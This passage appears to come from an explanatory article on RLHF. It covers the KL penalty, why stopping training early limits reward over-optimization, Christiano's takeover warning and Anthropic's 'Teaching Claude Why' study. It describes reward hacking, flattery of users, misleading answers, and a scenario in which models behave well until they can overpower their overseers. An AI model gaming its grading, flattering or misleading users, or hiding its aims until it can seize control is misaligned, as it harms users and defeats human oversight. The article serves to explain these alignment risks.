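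| Weight of the penalty, $\beta$ | Factor in favor of the false version, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Ideal policy's preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | True version, by about 4 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 148 | False version, by about 15 to 1 |
| 0.02 (InstructGPT's value) | About $5 \times 10^{21}$ | False version, practically always |

In the ideal policy described by the Bayesian formula, a single point of score at InstructGPT's KL penalty setting outweighs almost anything the starting model had learned. Nobody wants a policy like that, and real policies don't go that far because developers stop training long before they reach it. The protection therefore comes from stopping early, as Gao and colleagues found.

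A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good behavior either, because the penalty limits only how improbable the new behavior was under the starting model. If that model misleads the user in one answer out of 1,000, a policy that writes only such answers can have a KL divergence of 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a small, targeted change can alter a policy's behavior substantially.

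A reward model's scores can be wrong because it was trained on labelers' judgments, which contain errors. The supervised model that RLHF starts from may also flatter its users already.

Christiano's concern has grown. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. His reason was that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He had already made a similar argument in the 2023 discussion, where he wrote that systems trained for reward would sometimes behave well until they could overpower their overseers, and then take the reward by other means. The warning applies to automated grading as well as human approval, since a model can game either one.

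Some of the newer attempts to prevent this rely on imitation again. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories in which AIs behave well. Both kinds of text reduced misbehavior without giving the models a score to maximize. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehavior on a test with fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' behavior on the test but not in separate audits.
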